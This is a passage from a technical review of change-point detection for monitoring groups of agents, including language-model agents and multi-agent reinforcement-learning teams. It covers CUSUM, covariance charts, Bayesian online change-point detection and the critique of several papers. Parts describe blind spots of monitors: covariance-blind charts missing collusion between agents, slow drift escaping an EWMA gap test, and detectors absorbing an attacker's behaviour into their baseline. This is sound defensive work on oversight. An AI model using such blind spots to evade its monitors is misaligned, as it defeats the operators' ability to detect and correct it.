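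All these figures assume that successive observations are independent. When Wu tested charts with an ARL of 200 on readings that were positively correlated with previous values, the ARL fell to between 13 and 26. When each reading tended to reverse half of the last deviation, the ARL rose to between 500 and 4,600. An operator who takes the threshold from a published table could therefore get ten times as many false alarms as expected. The only way to avoid this is to set the threshold on data with the same correlation over time as the readings being monitored.

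### When only the correlation changes

The MEWMA and Crosier's CUSUM look for a shift in the means. Relations between agents can change without one.

Suppose two agents' standardised measurements are usually independent. The agents then start to coordinate, and the correlation between their measurements rises from 0 to 0.9 while each agent's mean and variance stay the same. Because the baseline correlation is 0, the chart computes T² = z<sub>1</sub>² + z<sub>2</sub>². Each square averages 1 before and after the change, so the mean of T² stays at 2.

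T² does respond somewhat to the change. The two squares now tend to be large together, so extreme values become more common, and the chart with a limit of 11.8 alarms every 77 observations on average instead of every 370. That is still very slow for such a drastic change, so an operator who relies on T² is poorly protected against independent agents that start to collude. The chart detects the opposite change much faster. If the normal correlation is 0.9 and the agents stop coordinating, the mean of T² jumps from 2 to 10.5 and the alarm takes about 3.5 observations.

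Detecting collusion of this kind requires a chart of the covariance itself. The simplest uses the product z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub>, whose mean is the correlation, which is 0 while the agents are independent and 0.9 afterwards. Single products are noisy, so the chart needs to average them. For independent agents and r = 0.1, an EWMA of the products has a standard deviation of 0.23, which puts three-sigma limits at ±0.69. After the change, the expected average passes 0.69 at the fourteenth observation. If the correlation rose to only 0.3, the expected average would stay inside these limits, and the operator would need a smaller r and a longer wait to detect the change. Products also have longer tails than Gaussian readings, so the operator has to estimate the false-alarm rate at three sigma by simulation.

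CUSUM can do better if the operator can name the correlation to look for. The log-likelihood ratio for a change from 0 to 0.9 is

ℓ = 0.83 + 4.74z<sub>1</sub>z<sub>2</sub> − 2.13(z<sub>1</sub>² + z<sub>2</sub>²).

This score is high when the product of the two measurements is large relative to their squares. After the change it averages 0.83 nats per observation, so the first-order rate at an ARL of 370 gives a delay of log(370)/0.83, or about 7 observations, compared with 77 for T². This average is also the mutual information between the two measurements after the change, the same quantity that fell to zero for the robots in the corridor.

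With more than two agents, the products form a matrix. The chart updates an estimate of the whole covariance matrix at each step,

S<sub>n</sub> = rX<sub>n</sub>X<sub>n</sub>′ + (1 − r)S<sub>n−1</sub>,

and then has to reduce it to one number. Ajadi, Wang and Zwetsloot (2019), in *A Review of Dispersion Control Charts for Multivariate Individual Observations*, found 30 articles on such charts, and many of the charts would miss a change in relations. Eight of the articles use the trace, the sum of the variances. The trace is unaffected when independent agents become correlated but keep their variances. The most cited article, from 1987, derives a CUSUM for the case in which all variances and covariances grow by the same factor, which leaves every correlation as it was.

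The determinant of the matrix, another common summary, can also mislead. Two independent measurements, each with variance 1, have a determinant of 1, and so do two measurements with variances of 2.29 and a correlation of 0.9. Bersimis and colleagues warn of such cases and suggest that operators monitor more than the determinant.

One of the charts that Ajadi and colleagues review suits groups of agents better. It measures separately how far the estimated matrix's diagonal entries, which reflect the variances, and its remaining entries, which reflect the correlations, are from normal. It standardises the two distances and bases its alarm on the larger, so the operator learns whether the agents have become more erratic or have changed how they relate to one another. The original article tested the chart with only two and three measurements, and the review finds little work on high dimensions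 or non-Gaussian data.

Even a perfect covariance chart can miss some relations between agents, because covariance measures only linear dependence between pairs. Suppose three agents each choose +1 or −1. The first two choose at random, and the third always chooses the product of their choices. Every pair of choices is independent, so the covariances are all zero, yet any two choices determine the third. To detect this relation, the monitor would have to chart the product of all three choices.

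### One faulty agent among a hundred

In large groups, noise from the other agents can hide a fault in one agent, a different difficulty that statisticians call dilution. With 100 independent streams, T² is the sum of 100 squared readings, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 14. If one agent's mean shifts by three standard deviations, the average of T² rises by 9, which is less than two thirds of the standard deviation of T².

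The alternative is to look at the largest single deviation. This rule works well for a fault in one agent but poorly for a small shift in all of them, because no stream stands out. The table shows the approximate mean wait, in observations, for each rule when applied to single observations without memory. Both rules have a false-alarm probability of 0.0027 per step, which puts the limit at about 144 for the sum and 4.2 standard deviations for the maximum.

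| Change | Sum of squares | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One stream of 100 shifts by 3 standard deviations | 58 | 8.5 |
| All 100 streams shift by half a standard deviation | 7 | 91 |

Each rule is many times slower than the other to detect the kind of change it doesn't suit. A compromised agent causes a change of the first kind, and an update to a model that all the agents share probably causes one of the second.

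In 2010 Yajun Mei proposed running a CUSUM, a chart that accumulates evidence over time, on each stream and adding up the results. The faults can begin at different times because each CUSUM estimates the starting point separately. But the sum includes the small fluctuations of all the healthy streams.

In 2013 Yao Xie and David Siegmund proposed a compromise, which assumes that a change affects only a small fraction q of the streams. For each possible change point, the detector adds up each stream's readings since then and standardises the total to get a value u, with negative values set to zero. The stream then contributes

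log(1 − q + q e<sup>u²/2</sup>).

With q = 0.01, a healthy stream with u = 1 contributes 0.0065, and a faulty one with u = 5 contributes 7.9. Under a plain sum of u²/2, they would contribute 0.5 and 12.5. So 99 healthy streams at u = 1 add about 50 to the plain sum but only 0.6 to this one, which makes the faulty stream easier to detect. Setting q = 1 gives the plain sum, while a very small q makes the rule behave much like the maximum. To choose q, the operator still has to guess how many agents a fault will affect.

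The maximum, Mei's sum and the mixture rule all score each stream separately, so they can detect a change in relations only if the monitor gives them a stream for each pair of agents, such as the product of the two agents' readings. In a group of 100 agents, two that begin to collude would alter just one of the 4,950 pairs, which is the sort of sparse change that the mixture rule and the maximum are meant for. Pairs that share an agent aren't fully independent, so the threshold should come from simulation.

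### How much reference data a covariance matrix needs

So far the covariance matrix has been treated as known. In practice the monitor estimates it from the reference period, and the number of entries to estimate grows with the square of the number of streams, from 3 for two streams to 55 for ten and 5,050 for a hundred. If there are no more reference observations than streams, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so T² can't be computed.

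Having just enough observations to invert the matrix isn't sufficient. Some combination of measurements will by chance have varied very little in the reference period, and the chart then treats ordinary variation in that direction as extreme. Bersimis and colleagues give the corrected limit for a chart with p streams and m reference observations:

L = [p(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m(m − p))] × F,

where F is the matching quantile of the F distribution with p and m − p degrees of freedom. The table applies this to ten streams. The second column gives the average false-alarm rate if the operator ignores the correction and uses the chi-square limit of 26.9. The third gives the limit that brings the rate back to 0.27%.

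| Reference observations | False alarms per observation with the uncorrected limit | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2% | 42.5 |
| 100 | 1.3% | 33.2 |
| 200 | 0.64% | 29.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.33% | 27.4 |
| Matrix known | 0.27% | 26.9 |

With 50 reference observations, five for each stream, the uncorrected chart raises about 16 times as many false alarms as intended. Correcting the limit brings the average false-alarm rate back to the intended level, but a fault then has to be much larger to cross it. With 200 observations, or 20 per stream, the limit is within about 11% of its ideal value. These figures assume independent Gaussian observations. Correlated readings carry less information, so a real monitor needs more of them.

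An operator with 100 agents and one measurement for each will seldom have thousands of observations from a period in which nothing changed. The operator can use a shrinkage estimator, which pulls the estimated matrix towards a simpler one, such as one with no correlations. This makes the inverse more stable but weakens the information about relations that the chart was meant to use. Alternatively, the operator can combine the measurements into a few scores before charting them.

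### A monitor for language-model agents

*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) takes this second route. Its monitor receives about 15 metrics from a group of language-model agents and their users, standardises each one against its last 80 values, and combines them into five scores, for capability, robustness, safety, interaction with people, and cost. It then compares each score with an EWMA of that score and applies a Mahalanobis test to all five together. The limit for the Mahalanobis test is the 99th percentile of the chi-square distribution, so even on ideal data that test alone would have an ARL of only 100.

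In the main experiment, the agents drift away from their assigned goal. The table gives the mean time to detection over ten runs, with its standard error, and the false-positive rate.

| Method | Seconds to detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on each metric | 12.3 ± 1.4 | 4.5% |
| Mahalanobis test alone | 10.1 ± 1.3 | 3.1% |
| EWMA thresholds alone | 9.8 ± 1.1 | 2.8% |
| Both tests combined | 5.6 ± 0.9 | 0.9% |

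These numbers come from event streams that Shukla generated to imitate groups of agents working on software modernisation, data quality and credit-risk memos. He inserted the faults himself. The paper also describes 8,400 events from two weeks of a real office assistant's logs, in which two people marked the anomalies, but it reports no separate results for them. The paper's code repository, Manishms18's *Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring*, lists a synthetic data generator and a sample file but no production logs.

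The results are also inconsistent. According to the paper's summary, the combined monitor saves 1.6 to 3.3 seconds across all types of fault compared with EWMA thresholds alone, and 2.3 to 3.9 seconds compared with fixed limits. But the savings for goal drift in the table are larger, at 4.2 and 6.7 seconds respectively. For safety violations, the text gives 4.2 seconds for the combined monitor and 11.7 for fixed limits, a saving of 7.5 seconds, which is also above the stated range.

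The low rate of false positives is hard to explain too. A monitor that raises an alarm when either of two tests does can't raise fewer false alarms than one of those tests alone at the same thresholds, so the combined monitor must have used stricter thresholds or counted its alarms differently. A comparison at equal sensitivity is more informative. When each method caught 95% of the anomalies, the false-positive rate was 7.5% for the combination, 10.4% for the Mahalanobis test, 12.2% for the EWMA thresholds and 18.6% for fixed limits. The combination still had the lowest rate, but its lead was smaller and its rate much higher than in the headline result.

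Times in seconds are also hard to apply to other systems, because the paper doesn't state how many events per second the simulation produced. The office assistant's logs averaged one event every 144 seconds. At that pace, a monitor would collect at most one observation in 5.6 seconds.

Shukla's monitor also differs from a standard EWMA chart, which compares a smoothed average with a fixed baseline so that a small lasting shift builds up. The monitor compares the latest score with the smoothed average, which itself moves towards the new level. At the default setting of 0.25, the gap after a sudden jump is 75% of the jump at the first observation, 56% at the second and 24% by the fifth. If the score drifts steadily, the gap never exceeds three times the change per step. This test therefore responds to sudden jumps but is likely to miss a slow drift, where memory should help most. The joint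 test also keeps updating its mean and covariance, so a lasting fault gradually becomes part of its baseline.

### Crowds and oscillators

Kor, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025), in *On Multi-entity, Multivariate Quickest Change Point Detection*, avoid estimating a large covariance matrix. They train a neural network called an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the normal sensor readings of a single entity, such as a person in a crowd. A large reconstruction error means the entity is behaving unusually. At each step, the detector summarizes the errors of all the entities by their mean, their variance across the group, or the distance between their distribution and the normal one. Because the detector uses the same network for every entity, the group can change size.

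A running sum of the pooled deviations then triggers the alarm. Kor and colleagues call it CUSUM, but it has no allowance and never resets. The deviations are absolute values, so the sum rises even while behaviour is normal. To compensate, the detector tests whether the current total is improbable given the earlier ones. Page's CUSUM rule is optimal because of its negative drift and reset, so the theorems about CUSUM don't apply to this sum.

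The tests of the detector used four simulated scenarios. In one, 20 people in a railway station flee from a suspicious object. In another, two groups collide in a corridor. A third has four chaotic oscillators coupled through a shared environment, and the simplest has ten streams whose mean or variance jumps. The results below use the mean of the errors as the pooled score.

| Test | Changes detected | Delay | Delay in observations | Runs with a false alarm |
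|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway station | 100% | 0.2 s | 2 | 0% |
| Corridor collision | 100% | 0.5 s | 5 | 0% |
| Coupled oscillators | 98% | 0.2 s | 20 | 2% |
| Jump in mean, ten streams | 100% | 1 s | 1 | 0% |
| Jump in variance, ten streams | 100% | 3 s | 3 | 0% |

Three more elaborate networks, each used in place of the simple autoencoder, detected 90% to 93% of the changes in the oscillators, with a delay of 1.2 seconds. Pooling by the variance or by the whole distribution raised detection on the oscillators to 100%, with delays of 0.3 and 0.2 seconds respectively.

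These changes are easy to detect, however. In the station everyone runs at once, and in the simplest test the mean of the noise jumps by four standard deviations in all ten streams. Averaging works best when a change affects the whole group, and none of the tests has a single faulty entity whose signal the others could dilute. The false-alarm figures come from short runs, which in the station last 40 seconds, with the change at 24 seconds. These figures don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm over a day of normal traffic.

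The oscillators come closest to a test of relations, since the coupling between them disappears at the change point. But a parameter inside each oscillator also rises from 24 to 27 at that point, which alters how each one moves on its own, and the detector may well have responded to that. The detector scores every entity separately, even though Kor and colleagues criticise independent detectors for overlooking interactions. Its pooled variance could pick up some changes in relations, because errors that begin to rise and fall together differ less from one another at any given moment, although the mean of the errors would keep the same average.

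A cleaner test would take each oscillator's record from a different run of the coupled system and combine the four into one data set. Each record would still be normal on its own, and only the relations between them would be missing.

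## What does Bayesian online change-point detection add?

Bayesian online change-point detection (BOCPD) continually updates the probability of every possible date for the latest change, and it continues through successive changes. CUSUM and the multivariate charts stop after raising an alarm. They give at best a rough date for the change and no probability that it really happened. Adams and MacKay published the version of BOCPD in general use in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). Paul Fearnhead and Zhen Liu independently worked out the same method that year.

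### The recursion, step by step

The method tracks the run length, r, which is the number of observations since the last change. If r = 5, the last five observations belong to the current regime and the earlier ones came before the change. If r = 0, the regime changed just after the latest observation, so the new regime has no data yet.

The operator supplies two things. The first is the hazard H, the probability that the current regime ends at the next step, given how long it has lasted. If regimes last 100 observations on average and a regime's age doesn't affect its chance of ending, the hazard is constant at 0.01. Adams and MacKay assumed an average regime length of 250 observations for rock measurements from a well and for daily stock returns, and 1,000 weeks for mining disasters.

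The other is a model of the data within a regime, with a prior for its unknown parameters. For example, a Gaussian stream might have standard deviation 1 and a mean drawn for each regime from a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If the last r observations add up to s, the model predicts the next one with mean vs and variance 1 + v, where v = 1/(r + 1/τ²). Each hypothesis about r therefore needs only a count and a sum. The fresh model is the case r = 0, where there are no data and the prediction comes from the prior alone.

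For every r, the detector stores a weight w(r), the joint probability of that r and all the data so far. A new observation X<sub>n</sub> sets off these steps:

1. **Predict.** For each r, compute π(r), the probability that the model fitted to the last r observations gave to X<sub>n</sub>.
2. **Grow.** If no change follows, the regime gets one observation older: w<sub>n</sub>(r + 1) = w<sub>n−1</sub>(r) π(r) (1 − H).
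3. **Change.** Any regime may also end here, so w<sub>n</sub>(0) is the sum of w<sub>n−1</sub>(r) π(r) H over all r.
4. **Normalise.** Divide every weight by their total, which turns them into probabilities.
5. **Update.** Add X<sub>n</sub> to the count and sum of each surviving hypothesis, and start a fresh one.

The list of hypotheses grows by one with each observation, so after 10,000 observations, the next one requires about 10,000 small calculations. Adams and MacKay suggest pruning the tail of the distribution once its total probability falls below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average number of calculations per observation then stays near the expected number of observations since the last change. But if the hazard is 0.00001, a program that deletes every hypothesis below 0.0001 would delete each new change before any data could support it. *ARCADE* (2025), a method for a single learning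 robot, instead keeps a fixed number of the most likely change histories.

### Two surprising observations

Suppose the hazard is 0.01, and a group of agents behaves steadily for a long time and then produces observations that are each 20 times more likely under a fresh model than under the old one. In the Gaussian case with τ = 3, a reading three standard deviations from the old mean gives a similar ratio of 18. For simplicity, assume every model that starts after the old regime has the same advantage of 20.

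Before the first surprising observation, the old regime has probability 0.99 and r = 0 has probability 0.01. The observation multiplies the 0.01 by 20, so the weights become 0.20 for a change and 0.99 for the old regime. The probability of a recent change is then about 0.18, which includes a small probability that a change occurs just after this observation. A second surprising observation raises the probability of a recent change to 0.81.

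| Surprising observations so far | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 | Old regime continues | Recent change, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | – | – | – | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.17 | – | – | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.76 | – | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The column for r = 0 stays constant because step 3 gives r = 0 a share H of every hypothesis's updated weight, and step 2 gives the rest a share 1 − H. With a constant hazard, the probability of r = 0 is therefore exactly H after every observation, whatever the data. Many people writing their first monitor miss this and set an alarm for when the probability of r = 0 is high, since r = 0 means "a change now". Depending on its threshold, that alarm will sound either after every observation or never.

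The alarm has to use the total probability that the last change was recent, such as r ≤ 10, where r is the number of observations since that change. This window must be short compared with the average regime, because a change within a long window is likely under the prior alone. At a hazard of 0.01, for example, the prior gives a probability of one half to a change within the last 70 observations.

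Some versions use a different convention. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2018), in *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences*, count the newest observation as the first of the new regime when r = 0, and score it under the prior. The probability of r = 0 then depends on the data, and would be 0.17 after the first surprise. Operators should check which convention their software uses before setting a threshold.

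### Shiryaev's earlier rule

The Bayesian treatment of the problem is much older than BOCPD. Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines (2023), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-Point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, trace the theory's main foundations to work by Albert Shiryaev in 1963. Shiryaev assumed a single change, known distributions f<sub>0</sub> and f<sub>1</sub> before and after it, and a constant hazard H. His rule tracks one number, the probability p<sub>n</sub> that the change has already happened:

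p<sub>n</sub> = qL / (qL + 1 − q), with q = p<sub>n−1</sub> + (1 − p<sub>n−1</sub>)H and L = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>)/f<sub>0</sub>(X<sub>n</sub>).

The detector raises an alarm when p<sub>n</sub> reaches a threshold. With H = 0.01 and L = 20, p<sub>n</sub> goes to 0.17 and then 0.81, nearly the same as in the table. The values differ slightly because BOCPD's total includes the chance of a change just after the latest observation.

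With a threshold of 0.95, at most 5% of the alarms from Shiryaev's rule are false, provided that changes follow the assumed hazard. When the threshold is set to meet a given false-alarm probability exactly, no other rule that meets it has a shorter average delay. This average is over change times that follow the assumed hazard, whereas CUSUM's optimality concerns the worst possible change time. If real changes are a hundred times rarer than assumed, far more than 5% of the alarms may be false.

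BOCPD lacks that proof of optimality but applies more widely. It doesn't require f<sub>1</sub> in advance, because it estimates each new regime from the data, and it continues past the first change. Adams and MacKay presented it as a way to predict the next observation and left the choice of an alarm rule to the user.

### What the probabilities are good for

In the CUSUM example of twelve readings, the change came at the eighth reading, but CUSUM dated it to the second. Bayesian detection instead gives a probability for each possible date. Assuming a known old mean of zero, a hazard of 0.01, τ = 3 and at most one change, the probability that a change has happened is about 0.77 after the twelfth reading. If one has, the eighth reading is the most likely start, at 36%, followed by the seventh at 22% and the second at 11%. An operator searching the update log would therefore begin around the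 eighth reading without ruling out earlier dates.

The detector also already has a model of the new regime. If the change came at the eighth reading, the detector predicts that the thirteenth will be about 1.6. A CUSUM chart would need a new reference period before it could resume monitoring.

This readiness is also a danger in monitoring. A few dozen observations after an attack begins, the change is no longer recent, so the alarm probability falls and the detector treats the attacker's behaviour as the current regime. The software should therefore keep an alarm active until a person clears it. Standard BOCPD also does not store old regimes, so if the agents return to their earlier behaviour, the detector has to relearn it from scratch.

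BOCPD can follow joint behaviour if its model describes all the agents together. The two robots in the corridor have four joint actions, two of which are collisions. The Laplace predictor, which Alami and colleagues use, is a simple model for such counts. It gives each outcome the probability (times observed + 1)/(observations + number of outcomes). After 100 meetings without a collision, the model based on those meetings gives a particular collision a probability of 1/104, and a fresh model gives it 1/4, 26 times as much. At a hazard of 0.01, the first collision raises the probability of a recent change to 0.22, and a different collision at the next meeting raises it to 0.86.

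Running BOCPD directly on joint actions doesn't scale to larger groups. Ten agents can have almost ten million joint actions. After 10,000 steps, a joint action that has never occurred before is only 1.001 times as likely under the fresh model as under the old one, so it provides almost no evidence of a change. BOCPD therefore needs the same kinds of summary as the control charts.

### What it costs

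Someone has to choose the hazard and the prior, and both affect the detection delay. In the example with a likelihood ratio of 20, lowering the hazard from 0.01 to 0.0001 delays detection by one or two observations. The probability of a change is then 0.04 after two surprises, 0.46 after three and 0.94 after four. The choice affects the delay more when the evidence is weak. For a shift of one standard deviation, a hazard ten times smaller adds about 4.6 observations to the delay, the same as a tenfold increase in ARL adds for CUSUM. Making τ ten times larger, to allow for very large faults, adds roughly another 4.6, because the fresh model then spreads its predictions over means that never occur.

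The operator can't set the ARL directly. Suppose the alarm sounds when a recent change is more likely than not, with τ = 3 and a known old mean. At a hazard of 0.01, a single reading more than 3.6 standard deviations from that mean triggers the alarm, which happens about once in 2,800 normal observations. At 0.001, the reading must exceed 4.2 standard deviations, which happens about once in 43,000. Runs of milder readings also cause false alarms, so the real ARL is shorter. The hazard therefore sets the alarm threshold as well as the assumed rate of change. An operator who wants a particular ARL has to find the right setting by simulation.

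Outliers are a worse problem. In the same Gaussian example with a hazard of 0.01, a single reading of 5 is 24,000 times as likely under the fresh model, and the probability of a recent change rises to 0.996. Even if the next reading is exactly at the old mean, the probability falls only to 0.63. About half of that 0.63 is the probability that the outlier was a one-observation regime followed by another change. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, starting from zero, would have risen to 4.5 and raised no alarm.

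### Robust versions

Knoblauch and colleagues explain why outliers remain a problem even under a model with heavier tails, such as Student's t distribution, which allows for occasional extreme readings. The decision to declare a change depends on the ratio between the outlier's probability under the old model and its probability under the fresh one. Heavier tails raise both probabilities, so the ratio changes little. In their simulations, the t version found nearly the same change points as the Gaussian one.

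They replaced the logarithmic score in Bayes' rule with one based on the β-divergence, a measure of the distance between distributions. Under the usual score, a reading's influence keeps growing the further it is from the prediction, whereas under theirs the influence eventually shrinks, so a very extreme reading has little effect. For linear regression models, they proved that with suitable settings and a mild condition on the predictive variance, no single observation can make a change more likely than no change. On real data, the share of detected changes that were false fell from over 90% to zero.

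The β version is slow because the detector must compute an approximation for every hypothesis at every step. *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) presents a version that avoids most of that computation. It fits the slope of the log-density instead of its height and gives extreme readings less weight. The updates become simple algebra again, and the method ran more than ten times faster than the β version. On Dow Jones index data from a day in April 2013 when share prices plunged for a few minutes and recovered, standard BOCPD declared three change points and the robust version declared none.

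Whether that is an improvement depends on the monitor's purpose. A detector should ignore an isolated spike caused by a garbled log entry, but not one caused by an agent deleting a database. An operator who uses a robust detector for lasting changes still needs a Shewhart chart, or a simple rule about forbidden actions, to catch single events.

### Learners that watch for change

Much of the evidence on agents comes from learners that use change detection to decide when to discard old experience. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) added BOCPD to a learner that chooses between options whose payoffs switch. Alami and colleagues extended the idea to Markov decision processes, the standard model of a reinforcement learner's environment. Each action in such a process usually leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities,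 but in their version the probabilities and rewards change at unknown times.

Their detector, restarted BOCPD, runs a Laplace predictor from every possible starting time. When a predictor that started later has more weight than the one that started at the last restart, the detector declares a change, and the learner discards its counts and starts again. This simple rule allows the proof that plain BOCPD lacks. With the right settings, the probability of any false restart before the next change stays below a chosen δ. When δ is small and the preceding stable period is long, the detection delay is of order log(1/δ)/D, where D is the divergence between the old and new distributions. No detector can achieve a better order. The guarantee limits the probability of a false alarm within one stable period, which is different from guaranteeing an ARL.

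In tests on randomly generated environments, Alami and colleagues compared the learner with four others and with an oracle that knew every change time in advance. The learner's cumulative reward came close to the oracle's. They plotted rewards but not detection delays, so the tests don't show how quickly the detector reacted. The theory also assumes that the changes don't depend on the learner's actions. In a group of agents this assumption usually fails, because the other agents adapt to the learner.

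### Opponents that switch strategy

Detecting a switch is easier if the other agent's possible strategies are known. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes Bayes-ToMoP, a method that gives a player a library of opponent strategies and the best response to each. After every episode, the method uses Bayes' rule and the reward to update the probability of each strategy. It also allows for an opponent that reasons in the same way about the player. The table gives average win rates in a two-player football game on a 7 × 7 grid, where the opponent had six fixed strategies.

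| Method | Opponent that reasons by Bayes' rule | Opponent that switches between fixed strategies | Opponent that alternates between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-ToMoP | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Bayes' rule over fixed strategies only | 49.8% | 99.4% | 66.3% |
| The same, with the opponent's past behaviour added | 71.6% | 99.5% | 78.9% |
| Neural network with an opponent model | 74.8% | 76.5% | 75.4% |

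Bayes-ToMoP took longer than the simpler Bayesian methods to detect switches between fixed strategies, because it first had to infer that the opponent wasn't reasoning about it. This lowered its win rate by about one percentage point. It uses a separate alarm to detect strategies outside its library, which triggers when the win rate over recent episodes falls below a threshold. Yang and colleagues note that a longer window makes this alarm more accurate but slower. The method handles only two players.

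The update in Bayes-ToMoP has no hazard. If an opponent plays one strategy for a long time, the probabilities of the others can shrink almost to zero, and a later switch then takes a long time to detect unless the software keeps every probability above some minimum. *Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) uses such a minimum and also tests a Bayesian filter that allows for switches at every step. One learner played 12 small games, with ten random seeds each, against three opponents that switched every 200 rounds and sometimes in between.

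The filter predicted the opponents' actions after a switch better than any other method. Yet it lost the most reward in the 100 rounds after each switch, 207.8 points in total compared with 163.0 for the learner that kept revising its models of the opponents. Predicting what an agent will do therefore doesn't guarantee responding well to it. The result is weaker evidence about detection, because the filter used fixed, randomly chosen opponent models. Shukla and colleagues leave a comparison with change-point methods to future work.

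*Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (Mridul, Khan and colleagues, 2024) solves a similar problem without Bayes' rule. Its detector keeps a running error for each policy the other agent might follow. After each observed action, it adds 1 − p to a policy's error, where p is the probability of that action under the policy, and subtracts an allowance. The error can't go below zero. When the error of the presumed policy reaches a threshold, the detector switches to the policy with the smallest error. This is CUSUM with a different score, except that the error is capped at the threshold.

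Suppose a policy takes its favourite of five actions with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.05. The average of 1 − p is 0.35 if the agent follows the policy and 0.80 if it acts at random. CUSUM's halfway rule would set the allowance midway between these, at 0.575. Mridul and colleagues tried settings between 80% and 99% of the way from the random average to the normal one. At 99%, the accumulated error of a correctly presumed policy falls by only 0.0045 per step on average, so ordinary randomness can easily push it to the threshold. They found that stricter settings identified the policy correctly more often, but warn that these may also cause false positives.

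In the test, two predators had to catch two prey on a 10 × 10 grid, and one predator changed its target every 100 steps. The other predator earned an average of 90.0 points per episode with the detector and 60.1 without it, over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes. The detector also reduced the standard deviation from 53 to 19, because the pair caught both prey more often. The comparison was with a standard learner that had no detector, so it shows that detecting the switch is worthwhile, but not that this detector is better than BOCPD or a CUSUM of log-likelihood ratios.

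### Has anyone compared BOCPD with CUSUM on a group?

As of December 2026, no published test appears to run both BOCPD and CUSUM on the joint behaviour of the same group of agents. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026), which studies teams in training, uses neither method.

The nearest comparison uses simulated robot swarms. In *Lightweight Change Detection for Adaptive Collective Perception in Dynamic Environments* (Siemensma, Travassos and colleagues, 2026), five or eight robots drove over black and white tiles, shared their readings and decided which colour was in the majority. The majority colour changed halfway through each 20-minute run. Each robot ran a CUSUM and two alternatives on the same readings. One alternative used PELT, an algorithm that searches the whole stored record for the best set of change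 points, and the other reset a robot's estimate when its confidence dropped.

After large changes, the robots' beliefs were more accurate with CUSUM than with either alternative. After small changes, this was true only if all the robots could communicate with one another. CUSUM was set leniently, with a 60% chance of a false alarm over a full run without a change. The robots followed fixed rules, and the floor changed rather than their behaviour towards one another, so we can't tell from this result which detector suits a group of learning agents.

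The robots' detector is still useful because it handles repeated changes, as BOCPD does, while storing only a few numbers. Each robot keeps a Bayesian estimate of the share of white tiles, uses it as the baseline for the CUSUM, and resets it after an alarm. The PELT method must store every reading, so it would not fit in the 32 kilobytes of memory of a common swarm robot. Unlike BOCPD, the robots' detector does not produce a distribution over change dates, and it has to relearn its baseline from scratch after each reset.

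## How well do the detectors work on teams trained by reinforcement learning?

How well the detectors work depends mostly on whether the agents have finished learning. A CUSUM on prediction errors can detect the most damaging kinds of interference within five steps when the agents' policies are fixed. A detector that monitored the rewards of two agents still in training took about 250 episodes to respond to a change, and a faster version did no better than chance.

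### Predicting a teammate's next action

In *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025) have the agents of a trained team monitor one another. For every teammate it can observe, each agent has a neural network that predicts the teammate's next action from what the agent has seen so far. The actions are continuous, like the forces on a robot's joints, so the network predicts a Gaussian distribution, computing a new mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ at every step. The network learns to do this from 5,000 to 20,000 episodes of normal play.

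Raw actions would give a poor baseline, because a walking robot pushes hard with one leg at one moment and relaxes it at the next. The detector instead scores each action a by its predicted density f, relative to the highest density the prediction allows:

z = log [ f(a) / f(μ) ] = −½ (a − μ)′ Σ<sup>−1</sup> (a − μ)

This score is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the action and the prediction, so it is zero when the teammate takes exactly the action the network predicted as most likely.

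The mean and variance of the score follow in three steps. Let d be the number of components in an action.

1. Write Σ as LL′ and the prediction error as a − μ = Lx. If the prediction is right, x consists of d independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. The factors L cancel against Σ<sup>−1</sup>, which leaves z = −½ (x<sub>1</sub>² + … + x<sub>d</sub>²).
3. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2. Their sum has mean d and variance 2d, so z has mean −d/2 and variance 2d/4 = d/2.

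The average score does not depend on μ or Σ. The teammate's actions and their predictability can vary with the situation, but its score averages −d/2 as long as it follows its policy. The operator therefore knows the mean in advance and can use an ordinary CUSUM to look for a lasting shift away from it.

The score also captures relations between agents, since the prediction depends on what the watching agent sees. Suppose a watcher can see which of the two robots in the corridor arrived first, and uses this to predict which side each will take. A robot that has lost the cue and picks a side at random will go against the watcher's prediction in half the meetings, even though its own log looks normal.

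### One step of the detector

For a robot with four joint forces, d = 4, so the score has mean −2 and standard deviation √2, or 1.41. The detector standardises each score and updates two sums with an allowance w:

C<sup>+</sup><sub>n</sub> = max(0, C<sup>+</sup><sub>n−1</sub> + (z<sub>n</sub> + 2)/1.41 − w)

C<sup>−</sup><sub>n</sub> = max(0, C<sup>−</sup><sub>n−1</sub> + (−2 − z<sub>n</sub>)/1.41 − w)

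Suppose both sums start at zero, w = 0.5, and all four components of x are 2, so the action is two standard deviations off in each direction. The squares add up to 16 and the score is −8. C<sup>−</sup> rises by 6/1.41 − 0.5 = 3.74, and C<sup>+</sup> stays at zero. If all four components had been 1, the score would have been −2, and any sum above zero would have fallen by up to 0.5.

C<sup>+</sup> rises when an agent becomes too predictable, perhaps because a fault has removed the normal randomness from its actions. It builds up slowly because no score can exceed zero, which limits its gain to 1.41 − 0.5 = 0.91 per step.

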